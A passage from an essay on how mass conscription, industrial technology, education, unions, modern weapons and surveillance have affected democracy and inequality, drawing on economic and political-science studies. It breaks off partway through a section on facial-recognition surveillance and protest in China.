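Legal equality did not bring political power or a more equal distribution of income. In the first national election, in 1890, only about 1 per cent of the population could vote. Nearly all men over 25 gained the vote in 1925, in peacetime. According to *The Evolution of Income Concentration in Japan, 1886-2002*, income was extremely concentrated until the Second World War, then became much less so between 1938 and 1945. Japan had been drafting men for 65 years by 1938. If the need for soldiers reduces inequality, it apparently does so only when a war demands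 a very large share of a country's people and wealth. Even then, the Japanese figures do not separate the effects of mobilisation from those of wartime destruction.

### Mass armies under autocrats

Prussia adopted universal military service in 1813 to drive out Napoleon. Its king had already agreed to abolish serfdom after a crushing defeat in 1806, and in 1815 he promised his subjects a constitution. He never granted one, and Prussia got its first constitution only after the revolution of 1848. The voting system introduced in 1849 divided men into three classes according to the taxes they paid. The richest 5 per cent of voters chose as many representatives as the poorest 83 per cent. This system lasted until 1918.

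In the 1860s the Prussian parliament refused to approve money for the king's army plans. The chief minister, Otto von Bismarck, collected the taxes anyway, and victories over Denmark and Austria made him popular enough to get away with it. In 1871 he gave all German men over 25 a vote for the new national parliament, the Reichstag. German conscripts thus gained the vote but not control of the government, because the chancellor answered to the emperor and the Reichstag could not remove him.

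In Russia, the need for a modern army seems to have helped end serfdom. Serfs had once served for 25 years, and a serf who joined the army was no longer his lord's property. This system required Russia to feed a huge army even in peacetime. In 1856, after Russia's defeat in the Crimean War, the future war minister Dmitry Milyutin argued that the country should train men for a short time and then send them home as a reserve. This was hard under serfdom because nobody wanted to send trained soldiers back to their masters. The tsar freed the serfs in 1861, and Milyutin introduced universal conscription in 1874. Historians disagree about how much his argument influenced the tsar.

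Russia had no elected national parliament until 1906, and the one it got had little power. During the revolution of 1905, some army units mutinied, but most obeyed orders and helped put the revolution down. By 1917, the government had called up about 15 million men to fight in the First World War. It fell that year after soldiers in the capital refused to fire on protesters. Men and women voted for a national assembly that November, but the Bolsheviks dissolved it after it had met for one day.

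Prussia and Russia both needed soldiers and made real concessions to peasants. They could still keep political power at the top because individual conscripts could not easily refuse to serve. An officer could punish one man who disobeyed, but not most of a regiment. Conscripts could turn their importance to the state into political power only if they organised or if discipline collapsed during a losing war.

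### Democracy after conscription

Democracy has survived a decline in the state's need for soldiers, which suggests that it does not depend on that need. Britain stopped calling men up in 1960 and the United States in 1973. France and Spain ended conscription in 2001, Italy in 2005 and Germany in 2011. None of them took the vote away from the classes that had supplied the conscripts. Costa Rica abolished its army after a civil war in 1948 and became one of the most stable democracies in Latin America. Worldwide, conscription has made no measurable difference to whether a democracy collapses or suffers a coup. Argentina, for example, had conscription when its army seized power in 1976.

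This is strong evidence against the idea that democracies need mass armies to survive. A reform can outlast its cause, and the vote is unusually durable because voters can punish politicians who try to take it away. Parties, courts and unions also have their own reasons to defend elections. But the test is incomplete, because most of these countries have been rich and at peace at home, and several relied on American protection. They also still needed their citizens as workers and taxpayers.

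Redistribution has proved less durable, at least in some countries. The top rate of American income tax was 91 per cent for most of the 1950s. It was still 70 per cent when the draft ended, then fell to 28 per cent by 1988, and is now 37 per cent. Britain's top rate on earnings stayed at 83 per cent until 1979, almost two decades after the country's last call-up, and had fallen to 40 per cent by 1988. In the Stanford News interview *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*, Scheve says the very high post-war rates are unlikely to return because future wars will probably rely on drones and professional soldiers. Without mass service, he thinks, people who want to tax the rich heavily have lost their most persuasive argument.

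The long delays make it hard to blame the end of conscription for the cuts. Unions were losing members, capital was moving more freely between countries, and many politicians had come to believe that high taxes discouraged investment. The effects on wealth also varied by country. According to Waldenström, the richest 1 per cent of Americans now own 35 to 40 per cent of private wealth, up from about 25 per cent in the mid-twentieth century. In most of western Europe, the richest 1 per cent own a quarter or less, and their share has barely changed since 1990. European countries ended conscription too, so that alone cannot explain why wealth became more concentrated in the United States. Most of western Europe also kept its public pensions and health care. Many voters use these and will defend them at elections, whereas few ever benefited directly from a 91 per cent tax rate.

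## Factories, schools and organised workers

Inequality fell after 1914 partly because of war and taxes, and partly because employers had begun to need a different kind of worker. In the early nineteenth century, British mill owners replaced skilled craftsmen with machines that women and children could tend. A century later, American car makers paid good wages to large numbers of men who could read instructions and adjust a machine. Mechanised production went with rising inequality at first and falling inequality later. Economists disagree about whether new technology was enough to cause the reversal, or whether workers first had to win the vote and form unions.

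### Wages that lagged behind output

*Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) compares the growth of wages and output in Britain. Its title refers to Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in the 1840s.

| Period | Output per worker, growth a year | Real wages, growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

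Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 per cent and real wages by 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years, real wages rose by 123 per cent and output per worker by 90 per cent. Profits rose from about 20 per cent of national income in the late eighteenth century to more than 40 per cent by the middle of the nineteenth.

Allen explains both halves of this story with a model in which capital is scarce at first. New machines made capital more valuable, so the rate of profit rose from about 10 per cent to over 20 per cent. In the model, only people with property save, and their savings pay for new machines and buildings:

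next year's capital = this year's capital − wear and tear + savings from profits and rents

In this model, higher profits led to more investment. By about 1850 there was enough capital to put the new technology to full use, and wages began to keep up with output. The model does not include bargaining, voting or unions.

Crafts (2020) argues in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* that the pause was less severe. He corrects the 46 per cent figure to 39 per cent and separates what a wage could buy from what it cost the employer. Cotton cloth was becoming much cheaper but bread was not, so a worker's wage rose faster when measured in the goods Britain produced than in the goods he bought. By this measure, labour's share of national income did not fall between 1800 and 1860, and profits grew at the expense of landowners' rents.

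The wage figures are uncertain too. Crafts mentions two other estimates of the rise in real wages between 1780 and 1840, 35 and 46.5 per cent, which would mean that wages lagged little, if at all, behind output. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) attributes the stagnation of wages to rapid population growth rather than machinery. Living standards probably lagged behind output, but it is doubtful that workers as a whole received a smaller share of what the country produced.

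### Machines that replace workers and machines that need them

Averages hide large differences between trades. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, compare cotton spinners with cotton weavers. In the early eighteenth century it took more than 50,000 hours of work to spin 100 pounds of cotton. By about 1795 it took 300. Many hand spinners lost their work, but the cheap yarn increased demand for weavers, who still used handlooms at home. Weaving was easy to learn and very well paid, and many former spinners took it up.

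Weavers had no similar trade to move into when mill owners adopted the power loom, because machines already did most of the spinning. A handloom weaver's average weekly earnings fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820. A weaver's weekly income could buy 281 pounds of food in 1797–1804, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat, but only 103 pounds in 1818–1825. Factory workers earned 124 pence in 1820, hardly more than in 1806, and they had to accept an employer's hours and discipline.

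The power loom cannot explain all of this fall. In 1820 Britain had only about 14,000 power looms and 240,000 handloom weavers, up from 184,000 in 1806. So many people entering an easily learned trade would have pushed pay down even without machines. Power looms probably did more damage in the 1820s and 1830s, when mill owners installed tens of thousands of them and weavers' earnings fell further.

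A simple example shows how a machine can raise output and still lower pay. Suppose that making cloth involves ten tasks, each accounting for a tenth of its value, and that workers do eight of them. If output is worth 100, workers earn 80. Machines then take over three of the workers' tasks, which cuts their share to half:

if output rises to 130, total pay = 0.5 × 130 = 65

if output rises to 200, total pay = 0.5 × 200 = 100

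Workers lose in the first case and gain in the second, but their share falls in both. It can recover if the industry creates new tasks that only people can do. Acemoglu and Johnson think such tasks were rare before the railways of the 1830s and became widespread only after about 1850, when industry began to need many more people for design, repair, maintenance and clerical work.

They add that workers also needed power to claim a share of the gains. Before 1832, fewer than one British man in ten could vote. Parliament banned unions from 1799 to 1824, while factory owners in the same district agreed not to hire workers who had left another mill.

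### Why elites gave poor men the vote

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that workers gained political power because elites feared a revolution. In their model, a rich minority governs a poor majority that usually cannot organise a revolt but occasionally can, perhaps during a slump. The elite could offer the poor money to prevent a revolt, but the poor know that the payments will stop when the danger passes.

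Some invented numbers show when money is enough. Suppose that the highest tax the elite could pay would give a poor family 50 a year. A revolution would make the family better off by only 30 a year, because fighting destroys much of what the rebels seize. People value money next year 10 per cent less than money now, so 50 every year from now on is worth 500 today, and 30 every year is worth 300. Let q be the chance that a revolt is possible in any future year. If the elite keeps power and pays only when it is in danger, its promise is worth

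50 + 450q

If q is 0.2, the promise is worth 140, and the poor would rather revolt. Only giving them the vote, which lets them collect the 50 every year, can prevent a revolt. If q is 0.6, the promise is worth 320, and the elite can keep power by paying the poor.

Acemoglu and Robinson's theory therefore predicts that a well-organised working class may be less likely to get the vote, because an elite under constant threat of revolution can be trusted to keep redistributing income. They use this to explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, introduced a welfare state without handing over control of the government. They later corrected the proposition that contains this result, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) comments on that correction.

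The vote makes a concession last only if the rich do not find it worthwhile to take the vote away again. In the model, taxation is limited because people move their capital out of the taxed economy if rates go too high. The elite therefore keeps some of its wealth under democracy, whereas it would lose everything in a revolution. In *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2000), Acemoglu and Robinson add that heavy redistribution gives the rich a reason to mount a coup.

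How much the rich lose from democracy depends partly on the kind of property they own. A field will grow wheat for a new owner, and the old owner can't take it abroad. A factory is worth much less without its managers, engineers, suppliers and customers, and its owner can invest the next year's profits in another country. Voters who want the factory to stay open therefore have a reason to tax it lightly. Acemoglu and Robinson mention in their first paper that some assets are harder to expropriate than others, and they developed the contrast between land and industry in a 2006 book. Landowners who rely on the law to keep their workers from leaving have even more to lose from democracy.

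Prussia fits this argument, since its great landowners controlled voting in the countryside and defended the three-class electoral system. British and French industrialists fit it less well, because they too opposed giving all men the vote. The theory also has an internal problem. If factories are hard to seize, the poor gain less from a revolution, so the elite has less reason to fear one. The rich may therefore be no more likely to concede democracy, even if industrial wealth means they would lose less under it.

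### Evidence from the British Reform Acts

The Reform Act of 1832 followed the Swing riots, a wave of rural unrest in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. The economists Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth have shown that riots were more common where farmers had adopted the machines. In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies. They found that voters who had seen the violence up close were more likely to elect politicians who supported reform.

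Members of Parliament seem to have had other motives. In *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?* (2019), Aidt and Franck studied how members voted on the reform bill in March 1831. Peaceful campaigning and mass support for reform were important influences on their votes, and some members backed the bill because their counties would gain seats. Violence in towns had some influence, but violence in the countryside had none.

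The 1832 Act does not fit the theory well, because it left most of the poor without a vote. The electorate rose to 813,000 in a population of about 24 million. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, extending the vote makes a promise to the poor believable only if the poor become the majority of voters. They quote the prime minister, Earl Grey, as saying he wanted to prevent a revolution, but Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, argues that they misinterpret his statements.

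Cox, Fresh and Saiegh (2023), in *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform*, argue instead that the reformers wanted to weaken the king and his allies, who could buy elections. The reformers gave the vote to property owners, who were too independent to bribe easily, and took it away from many poor men who lived outside the towns where they voted. The electorate shrank in about a third of the surviving boroughs. The gentry had long opposed professional police because they feared the Crown would control the police. This objection disappeared once elected taxpayers controlled the money, and towns soon set up police forces. In 81 towns that did so in 1836, police accounted for 23 per cent of local spending the next year. If Cox and colleagues are right, the elite responded to disorder partly by preparing to suppress it.

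The Reform Act of 1867 fits the theory better. It followed an economic slump and riots in Hyde Park in 1866, raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million, and made working men the majority in every urban constituency. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2011) found that European governments between 1820 and 1938 were more likely to extend the vote after revolutions in neighbouring countries. This is useful evidence because a foreign revolution is less likely than a local riot to result from a country's own politics.

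The link between wider voting rights and lower inequality is weaker. Acemoglu and Robinson report an income Gini for England and Wales of 0.400 in 1823, 0.627 in 1871 and 0.443 in 1901, which puts the peak close to the voting reforms of 1867 and 1884. But Boix (2023), in *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism*, uses other estimates in which the share of the richest fifth was already falling, from 63 per cent in 1801 to 58 per cent in 1867. Scheidel (2021), in *Beyond technology and wages*, concludes from several studies that democracy alone has had little effect on economic inequality.

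### Manchester, Detroit and Silicon Valley

Boix reverses part of Acemoglu and Robinson's argument. In their account, rising inequality leads to unrest, which brings democracy, and democracy then reduces inequality. In his, changes in production made incomes more equal first, and that made democracy acceptable to the rich. He names three stages after the places that best represent them:

| | Manchester | Detroit | Silicon Valley |
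|---|---|---|---|
| Main period | Nineteenth century | Early twentieth century to the 1970s | Since about 1980 |
| Workers whom employers needed most | Unskilled | Semi-skilled and skilled | Highly skilled |
| Pay gaps | Wide | Narrowing | Widening |
| Politics | Few could vote | Nearly all adults could vote, and parties were moderate | Distrust, abstention and populist parties |

In the Manchester stage, factory owners split a craft into simple steps and then mechanised them. The share of skilled workers in American manufacturing fell from 39 per cent in 1850 to 23 per cent in 1910. In the Detroit stage, electric motors and the assembly line eliminated much of the unskilled work. The share of common labourers in the American iron and steel industry halved between 1910 and 1931, while large companies hired more clerks and managers. Average pay in the car industry rose from $594 a year in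 1904 to more than $1,600 in 1924, although prices roughly doubled in that time.

Income inequality broadly rose during industrialisation and later fell. In Britain and the United States, the Gini coefficient for incomes was around 0.50 in the early decades of industrialisation and rose until the last third of the nineteenth century. In Japan, which industrialised later, it rose until the Second World War. After these peaks, it fell in all three countries. In England and Wales, the richest tenth received almost half of all income in 1914 and less than 30 per cent in the late 1960s.

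Since then inequality has risen again, by different amounts in different countries. In official statistics, the Gini for household income in the United States rose from about 0.40 in 1980 to 0.49 in 2022. In Britain it rose from about 0.27 in 1979 to 0.34 in 1990 and has changed little since. In Japan it rose from about 0.30 in the mid-1980s to 0.33 in 2018. These countries define income differently, so the changes are more meaningful than the levels.

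Boix attributes the latest rise in inequality mainly to computers, which took over routine work in factories and offices and made highly educated workers more productive. Routine jobs employed almost 45 per cent of working-age Americans until the mid-1980s and 31 per cent in 2014. Cheap communication also let companies move production to poorer countries. By recent estimates, this accounts for about a third of the lost jobs. Between 1975 and 2016, American output per hour doubled while median earnings stayed flat.

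Politics changed after pay did, as mainstream parties lost voters. Until 1970, about 70 per cent of all eligible voters in western Europe chose a mainstream party. By 2010 only 45 per cent did, partly because far more people stayed at home. Yet no rich democracy has gone back to a restricted vote. Carles Boix thinks this is because people in rich countries have more to lose from conflict and the wealthy can bear taxes more easily. In GovAI's *Carles Boix and Sir Tim Besley on Democratic Capitalism at the Crossroads*, he says that American income per head was about $2,500 in 1870 and is now about $30,000, both in 1990 dollars.

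The three stages are a helpful outline, but their timing is only approximate. Ford introduced the moving assembly line in 1913, and American inequality rose during the 1920s. After the First World War, 28 countries had competitive elections in which all men could vote, but only 13 did in 1940. Germany, one of the most advanced industrial economies, was among the democracies that collapsed.

Japan is harder still to explain by production methods alone. Scheidel notes that the country industrialised by exporting both before and after 1945, but inequality rose in the first period and stayed low in the second. Boix could reply that pre-war Japan still relied heavily on textile mills with unskilled workers. But inequality fell sharply between 1938 and 1945, much too fast for a change in the skills that factories needed to be the cause.

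### The race between schooling and technology

A technology that needs skilled workers does not have to widen pay gaps if there are enough of them. The economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz developed this idea in *The Race between Education and Technology* (2008). New technology raises the demand for educated workers, schools and universities raise the supply, and the extra pay that educated workers receive depends on which grows faster:

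growth in the pay gap = (growth in demand − growth in supply) / σ

Here demand and supply refer to graduates relative to other workers, and σ measures how easily employers can use one group in place of the other. Goldin and Katz estimate σ at about 1.6. Between 1960 and 1980 the relative supply of American graduates grew by about 3.8 per cent a year, and the pay gap between graduates and workers who had only finished high school barely changed. Demand must therefore have grown at about the same rate as supply. Between 1980 and 2005 supply grew by only 2 per cent a year, and the gap widened by about 0.9 per cent a year. This implies that demand grew by 2 + 1.6 × 0.9, or about 3.4 per cent a year.

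Demand for graduates was therefore growing no faster in the age of the personal computer than before it. The pay gap widened because the number of graduates grew more slowly. This is a serious problem for any account that blames the wider gap on computers alone.

The same reasoning helps explain the Detroit stage. In 1910 about 9 per cent of American 18-year-olds had finished high school, and by 1940 about half had. Industry's demand for people who could read a blueprint or keep accounts grew, but the supply from schools grew even faster, so the extra pay for such skills fell.

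Supply and demand do not fully explain changes in the extra pay for skill. Scheidel points out that it collapsed suddenly around the two world wars, whereas the education of a whole workforce changes slowly. Politics also affects the supply of education. American towns built high schools with local taxes, and Acemoglu and Robinson argue that mass schooling in Europe was one of the benefits poor voters obtained.

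### Organised workers or scarce skills?

Acemoglu and Johnson claim that workers shared in the gains from industry only when they could bargain and vote and employers adopted technology that created new tasks for people. The main rival explanation is that pay depends on the supply of and demand for skills. In *Democratic capitalism at the crossroads*, Boix uses it to explain the twentieth century, saying that incomes became more equal because industry needed more skilled workers, not because of wars or bargaining between unions and employers.

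If scarce skills explain inequality, most changes in inequality should come from changes in the pay gap between people with different levels of education. If power matters too, pay should change when workers gain or lose the right to organise, even if their education stays the same. Countries with similar technology could then have quite different levels of inequality.

British history is hard to reconcile with Acemoglu and Johnson's argument if they mean that both conditions were always necessary. They accept that real wages grew steadily from the mid or late 1830s, but most farm workers and miners could not vote until 1884, and only about one worker in ten belonged to a union in 1892. Wages therefore began to rise decades before most workers had organised power, as Allen's model would predict. Unions and votes may have mattered more for hours and safety, or for how much wages rose later.

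Evidence from the United States supports the claim more strongly. Henry Farber, Daniel Herbst, Ilyana Kuziemko and Suresh Naidu (2021) used opinion polls going back to 1936 to find out who belonged to unions. When unions were at their largest, their members were less educated than other workers but earned 10 to 20 per cent more than similar people outside unions. To test whether unions reduced inequality, they looked at states where federal support for unions in the 1930s and 1940s had led to unusually rapid growth in membership. Inequality fell more in those states than education alone would predict, although they also had more of the industries that expanded during the war.

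Autor, Goldin and Katz (2020) calculate that wider pay gaps between education groups account for 75 per cent of the rise in American wage inequality between 1980 and 2000, but only 38 per cent of the rise between 2000 and 2017. Most of the later increase was among people with similar schooling. Causes other than skill may therefore explain more of it, including the decline in union membership from about a third of American workers in the 1950s to about a tenth today.

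Machines that replaced particular groups of workers are another cause. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2022) estimate that automation explains 50 to 70 per cent of the changes in the American wage structure between 1980 and 2016. Workers who had specialised in routine tasks in industries that automated quickly lost the most. This finding supports the distinction between technology that replaces workers and technology that assists them. It does not show that another path was available, because nobody can observe the technology that companies might have developed instead.

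Organised workers can also push technology in a direction that harms their own interests. When skilled cotton spinners in Lancashire went on strike in the 1820s, mill owners asked the engineer Richard Roberts to design a spinning machine that would not need them. His machine made it possible to replace them with cheaper workers, but the spinners kept most of the jobs. The historian William Lazonick attributes this partly to their role in supervising their own assistants, and later to their strong unions.

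Differences between countries also suggest that institutions affect inequality. Computers spread throughout the rich world, but Boix reports that incomes became most unequal where governments regulated the economy least. Some European countries kept pay gaps steady, though he thinks this slowed the growth of private employment. If so, strong bargaining rights protected people with jobs better than people looking for work.

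Workers can sometimes gain without either unions or more schooling. After the pandemic of 2020, American employers were so short of staff that low-paid workers could easily find a better job. Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew (2023) found that rapid wage growth at the bottom reversed about a third of the rise in wage inequality since 1980. The gains were greatest for young people without degrees. Few of them belonged to a union, but they were the most likely to change employers.

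## Modern weapons, surveillance and repression

The factories that eventually gave European workers more bargaining power also produced machine guns, and later tanks and aircraft. These weapons let a government control more people with fewer soldiers. In 1884, the year Britain gave most farm workers and miners the vote, Hiram Maxim built the first machine gun that reloaded itself. Until 1914, British forces used the gun mostly against Africans and Asians, who had no say in how Britain governed them.

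### Colonial conquest

At Omdurman in 1898, an army of about 26,000 British, Egyptian and Sudanese soldiers with artillery and Maxim guns killed more than 10,000 Sudanese opponents and lost about 50 men. According to Hariri and Wingender, historians widely cite better weapons as an important reason a few small European countries came to dominate the world.

European governments also tried to keep modern weapons from the people they ruled. In 1890 they agreed to restrict the sale of rifles across most of tropical Africa. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, the British reserved nearly all artillery for British soldiers. In 1881 about 70,000 British and 125,000 Indian soldiers controlled a country of roughly 250 million people, a military participation ratio of less than 0.1 per cent. An army this small could control India partly because of its weapons and partly because many Indian princes,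 landowners and officials cooperated with British rule.

Colonial soldiers gained much less from military service than European conscripts did. More than a million Indians served in the First World War, but in 1919 Britain gave about 5 million of India's 300 million people a vote for provincial councils with limited powers.

Imported rifles sometimes prevented conquest. Emperor Menelik II of Ethiopia bought large numbers of them from European dealers, defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896 and kept his country independent. But he and his nobles commanded the men who carried the rifles, so the victory did not give ordinary Ethiopians power over their rulers.

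### How a small force can control a crowd

Suppose 100,000 people demonstrate in a capital city. If one soldier with a musket can hold off five of them, the ruler needs 20,000 soldiers. If machine guns, armoured vehicles and helicopters let each soldier hold off 50, he needs only 2,000. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why modern weapons make it easier to secure soldiers' loyalty. The ruler would have to recruit 20,000 soldiers from much the same families as the crowd, but he can pick 2,000 men from his own region or religious group and pay them well.

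Modern weapons are expensive, but they do far more damage for the money than older ones. Scientia's *Democratisation Becomes Less Likely When Arms Technology Surpasses Economic Development* reports that an assault rifle costs the American government only 2.5 times as much as a flintlock did in the early nineteenth century. Hariri and Wingender also find that, among states with the same military budget, those with more advanced weapons have fewer soldiers. Britain saved money this way in Iraq in 1922, when it put the air force in charge of the country's defence, because eight squadrons that could bomb rebellious villages were much cheaper than a large garrison.

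### Are well-armed autocrats harder to remove?

In *Jumping the Gun*, Hariri and Wingender (2023) recorded when each independent country adopted 29 military technologies between 1820 and 2010, from early breech-loading rifles to combat helicopters. They asked whether autocracies with more of these weapons were less likely to become democracies.

A simple comparison would be misleading, because a ruler who is already secure may find it easier to buy weapons. Hariri and Wingender therefore predicted each country's weapons from what other countries had adopted, giving more weight to those nearby. Suppose that one country 500 kilometres away has 20 of the technologies and another 2,000 kilometres away has 10. The nearer one counts four times as much, so a simplified version of the prediction is

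(4 × 20 + 1 × 10) / 5 = 18

A ruler can't choose what his neighbours buy, so this prediction does not depend on how secure he is. Hariri and Wingender use it to estimate that autocracies with the most advanced weapons are about 1.3 percentage points less likely to become democracies in a given year than those with the least advanced. Over ten years, the estimated difference is about 14 points. This is a large effect because democratisation is rare. In their summary, autocracies with better weapons than the median are only half as likely to democratise as others at the same level of income.

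The method works only if neighbours' weapons affect a country's politics solely through the weapons it acquires itself, which is doubtful. Hariri and Wingender later found that states adopted a weapon about three years sooner when a neighbour had it, probably because they felt threatened. A threatened country might also accept military rule or emergency powers, whatever weapons it owned. To address such concerns, the 2023 paper tested whether the prediction was related to income, trade, wars or military disputes, and found no clear link.

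Sen, Maitra and Cameron (2023) retested the results in *A Comment on Jumping The Gun*. The main estimates hardly changed when they gave older weapons less weight or left out one country, decade or region at a time. They also shuffled the predictions at random 1,000 times to see how often chance would produce links to income, wars, trade and military disputes as strong as the real ones. This happened once for income, 21 times for wars, and never for trade and military disputes, so neighbours' weapons may be related to other things that affect democracy. But shuffling also removes the resemblance between neighbouring countries and between one year and the next, which can make coincidences look meaningful. The link between weapons and autocracy is solid, but it is less certain that weapons cause autocracy.

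Hariri and Wingender's 2025 dataset extends the record to 2023 and includes armed drones, which are too new for anyone to estimate their long-term effect. The 2026 version, *Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023*, covers 31 technologies, including ballistic missiles. The data record whether a country had a weapon but not how many it had, so an air force with three jets counts the same as one with 300.

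The 2025 work also looked at what followed resistance to autocratic governments. The probability of democratisation was 15 percentage points higher a year later where the government had less advanced weapons than the median autocracy. The increase was small where weapons were more advanced, and could easily have been due to chance. This evidence is closer to the mechanism the theory describes, but it is only a correlation.

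### The coercive imbalance

A country has a coercive imbalance when its weapons are more advanced than its economy. Hariri and Wingender argue that this is normal outside Western Europe. In 2010 the poorest countries had lower incomes per head than the richest had in 1820, but on average they had adopted as many military technologies as the richest had by the 1960s. A ruler can buy tanks from abroad in a year, but the firms, schools and cities that organised opposition tends to come from take generations to build.

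In Western Europe, weapons and industry developed together. Krupp made steel before it made guns, and Henry Bessemer developed a cheap way to make steel because he wanted stronger artillery. The same steel went into railways and factories, whose workers soon demanded political rights. Governments there gained new means of repression at about the same time as their subjects gained new ways to resist, whereas other regions usually had steel guns long before they had steel mills.

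JOP Blog's *Arms and the Disadvantage of Technological Backwardness* summarises a second study by Hariri and Wingender, which found that coercive imbalances since 1850 led to less democracy, more repression and more corrupt bureaucracies. Early states counted harvests and people so that they could tax them, but a ruler who can stay in power with a small, well-equipped force has less need for taxes or conscripts, and so less reason to build an honest administration.

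The theory fits some countries better than others. South Korea's military-backed government had American tanks and jets but gave way to mass protests in 1987, after a quarter-century of rapid growth had made the country much less unbalanced. China has also grown rich but has not become democratic.

### When soldiers refuse

A ruler who needs only 2,000 soldiers still needs them to obey. In 2000 Slobodan Milošević, the president of Yugoslavia, tried to steal an election, and a huge crowd gathered in Belgrade, the capital. The political scientist Chenoweth (2025) recounts in *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements* that police received an order to fire and pretended not to hear. Activists listening on stolen walkie-talkies realised they had won.

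Soldiers with advanced weapons can still refuse to use them. In the Philippines in 1986, the government sent combat helicopters towards a camp held by rebel soldiers, but the crews landed there and joined the rebels. In Bangladesh in 2024, security forces had already killed hundreds of protesters when the army decided not to fire on crowds marching into the capital, and the prime minister fled. Refusal has to be widespread to stop a crackdown, however. A Chinese general refused to lead his troops into Beijing in 1989, but other units went in and killed hundreds of people, perhaps many more.

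Hariri and Wingender found that advanced weapons made every kind of regime change less likely except military coups, which shows that rulers still depend on their armed forces. Bargaining power may therefore pass from the population to a smaller group of soldiers, who can use it for themselves. In Madagascar in 2025, an army unit refused to shoot protesters and joined them, and its colonel then took power.

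According to Chenoweth, autocrats have learned to guard against refusals to follow orders. They teach recruits that protesters are foreign agents, pay off their inner circle and purge anyone they suspect. They divide the security forces into separate organisations, so that if one defects, the others may stay loyal. These measures would be unnecessary if weapons could operate without soldiers.

### How often unarmed movements win

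Chenoweth finds that over the past 125 years, unarmed movements to overthrow a government or win independence have succeeded about twice as often as armed ones. One reason is that soldiers are more reluctant to shoot unarmed people. Peace Science Digest reports that since 1955, governments have carried out mass killings against 23 per cent of nonviolent campaigns and 68 per cent of violent ones. The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of staying unarmed, because people may take up arms mainly against governments that have already shown they will kill protesters.

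Nonviolent and violent movements both fail more often now. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded more than half the time between 1940 and 2010. Peace Magazine's *Newsworthy*, reporting Chenoweth's research, puts their success rate since 2010 at less than 34 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for violent revolutions. Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab* reports that mass movements demanding democracy have lost about 90 per cent of the time since 2010. The estimates differ partly because the second includes more recent years and may leave out campaigns for independence.

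Heavy weapons alone cannot explain this decline, because most autocracies already had tanks and aircraft in the 1980s, when unarmed movements were winning in the Philippines, Poland and East Germany. The change after 2000 was more likely in how governments used their forces and what they knew about their opponents. Movements may have changed too, since Peace Magazine attributes the decline partly to their size.

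### Why insurgents can beat better-armed states

Better weapons are a considerable advantage in wars between states. Hariri and Wingender found that in 103 such wars, countries that attacked with superior weapons won 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for those with inferior ones. Wars against insurgents have gone differently. The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft found that the much weaker side won about one in eight unequal wars in the early nineteenth century and roughly half of those after 1950.

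Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson (2009) studied 286 insurgencies since 1800 and found that governments with more mechanised armies were less likely to win. One possible reason is that soldiers who travel in vehicles and bring their own supplies have less contact with villagers, so they find it harder to tell insurgents from everyone else.

Advanced weapons are also reaching armed groups. Burilkov's *The democratisation of asymmetry* gives the example of the Houthis, an Iran-backed Yemeni movement whose attacks disrupted Red Sea shipping despite the presence of Western warships.

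The insurgent victories in Vietnam and Afghanistan are weaker evidence that people can overthrow a dictator than they appear. The United States and the Soviet Union could withdraw when they were losing, while a dictator who loses may be killed. The insurgents also received weapons or shelter from other countries. And their victories did not give ordinary people much political power, since Vietnam became a one-party state and the Taliban abolished elections.

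### Printing, radio and the internet

People need to know that others will join them before they risk a protest, and governments need to know who is planning one. New ways of communicating can help both. In 1525 German peasants printed about 25,000 copies of their demands within two months, but the princes' armies still crushed the revolt. Printing had more lasting effects on religion. The economist Jared Rubin found that cities with a press by 1500 were 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1600. Governments responded by licensing printers and banning books.

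Broadcasting was easier to control because a country needed only a few transmitters. Before 1933, the German government kept the Nazis off the radio, and Maja Adena and colleagues (2015) found that the party gained less support where reception was better. Within weeks of Hitler becoming chancellor, the Nazis controlled the same equipment, and the party gained more support where reception was better.

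The internet lets anyone publish, but governments can still interfere with people's connections. Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova (2020) found that 10 per cent more users of the Russian social network VK led to 19 per cent more protesters in 2011, but that VK also increased support for the government. After the 2021 coup in Myanmar, Chenoweth reports, the new rulers shut off the internet to stop people from organising. They turned it back on when news of an especially cruel killing would frighten people, then shut it off again before anyone could organise a response.

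Watching people individually used to take a lot of labour. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff and more than 170,000 informers in a country of 16 million, and the regime still fell. Fear also leads people to hide their views from rulers. In December 1989, Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania addressed a crowd that his officials had assembled and was visibly shocked when it jeered. He was executed four days later. Automated surveillance could help rulers watch more people with fewer staff and find opponents who hide their views.

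### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence on whether such surveillance works comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). They used news reports to identify 9,267 protests, public demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They also searched nearly three million government contracts and found about 28,000 in which police and other security agencies bought from makers of facial-recognition software.

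Local authorities bought more of this technology in the three months after unrest. But that makes its effect hard to measure, because places with many protests would also have many cameras and contracts. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest but which no official can control. They let a computer choose, from 18 kinds of weather data and their combinations, those that best predicted unrest. Then they asked whether such weather led to less unrest in places where security agencies had already bought more facial recognition:

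effect of weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × security agencies' AI

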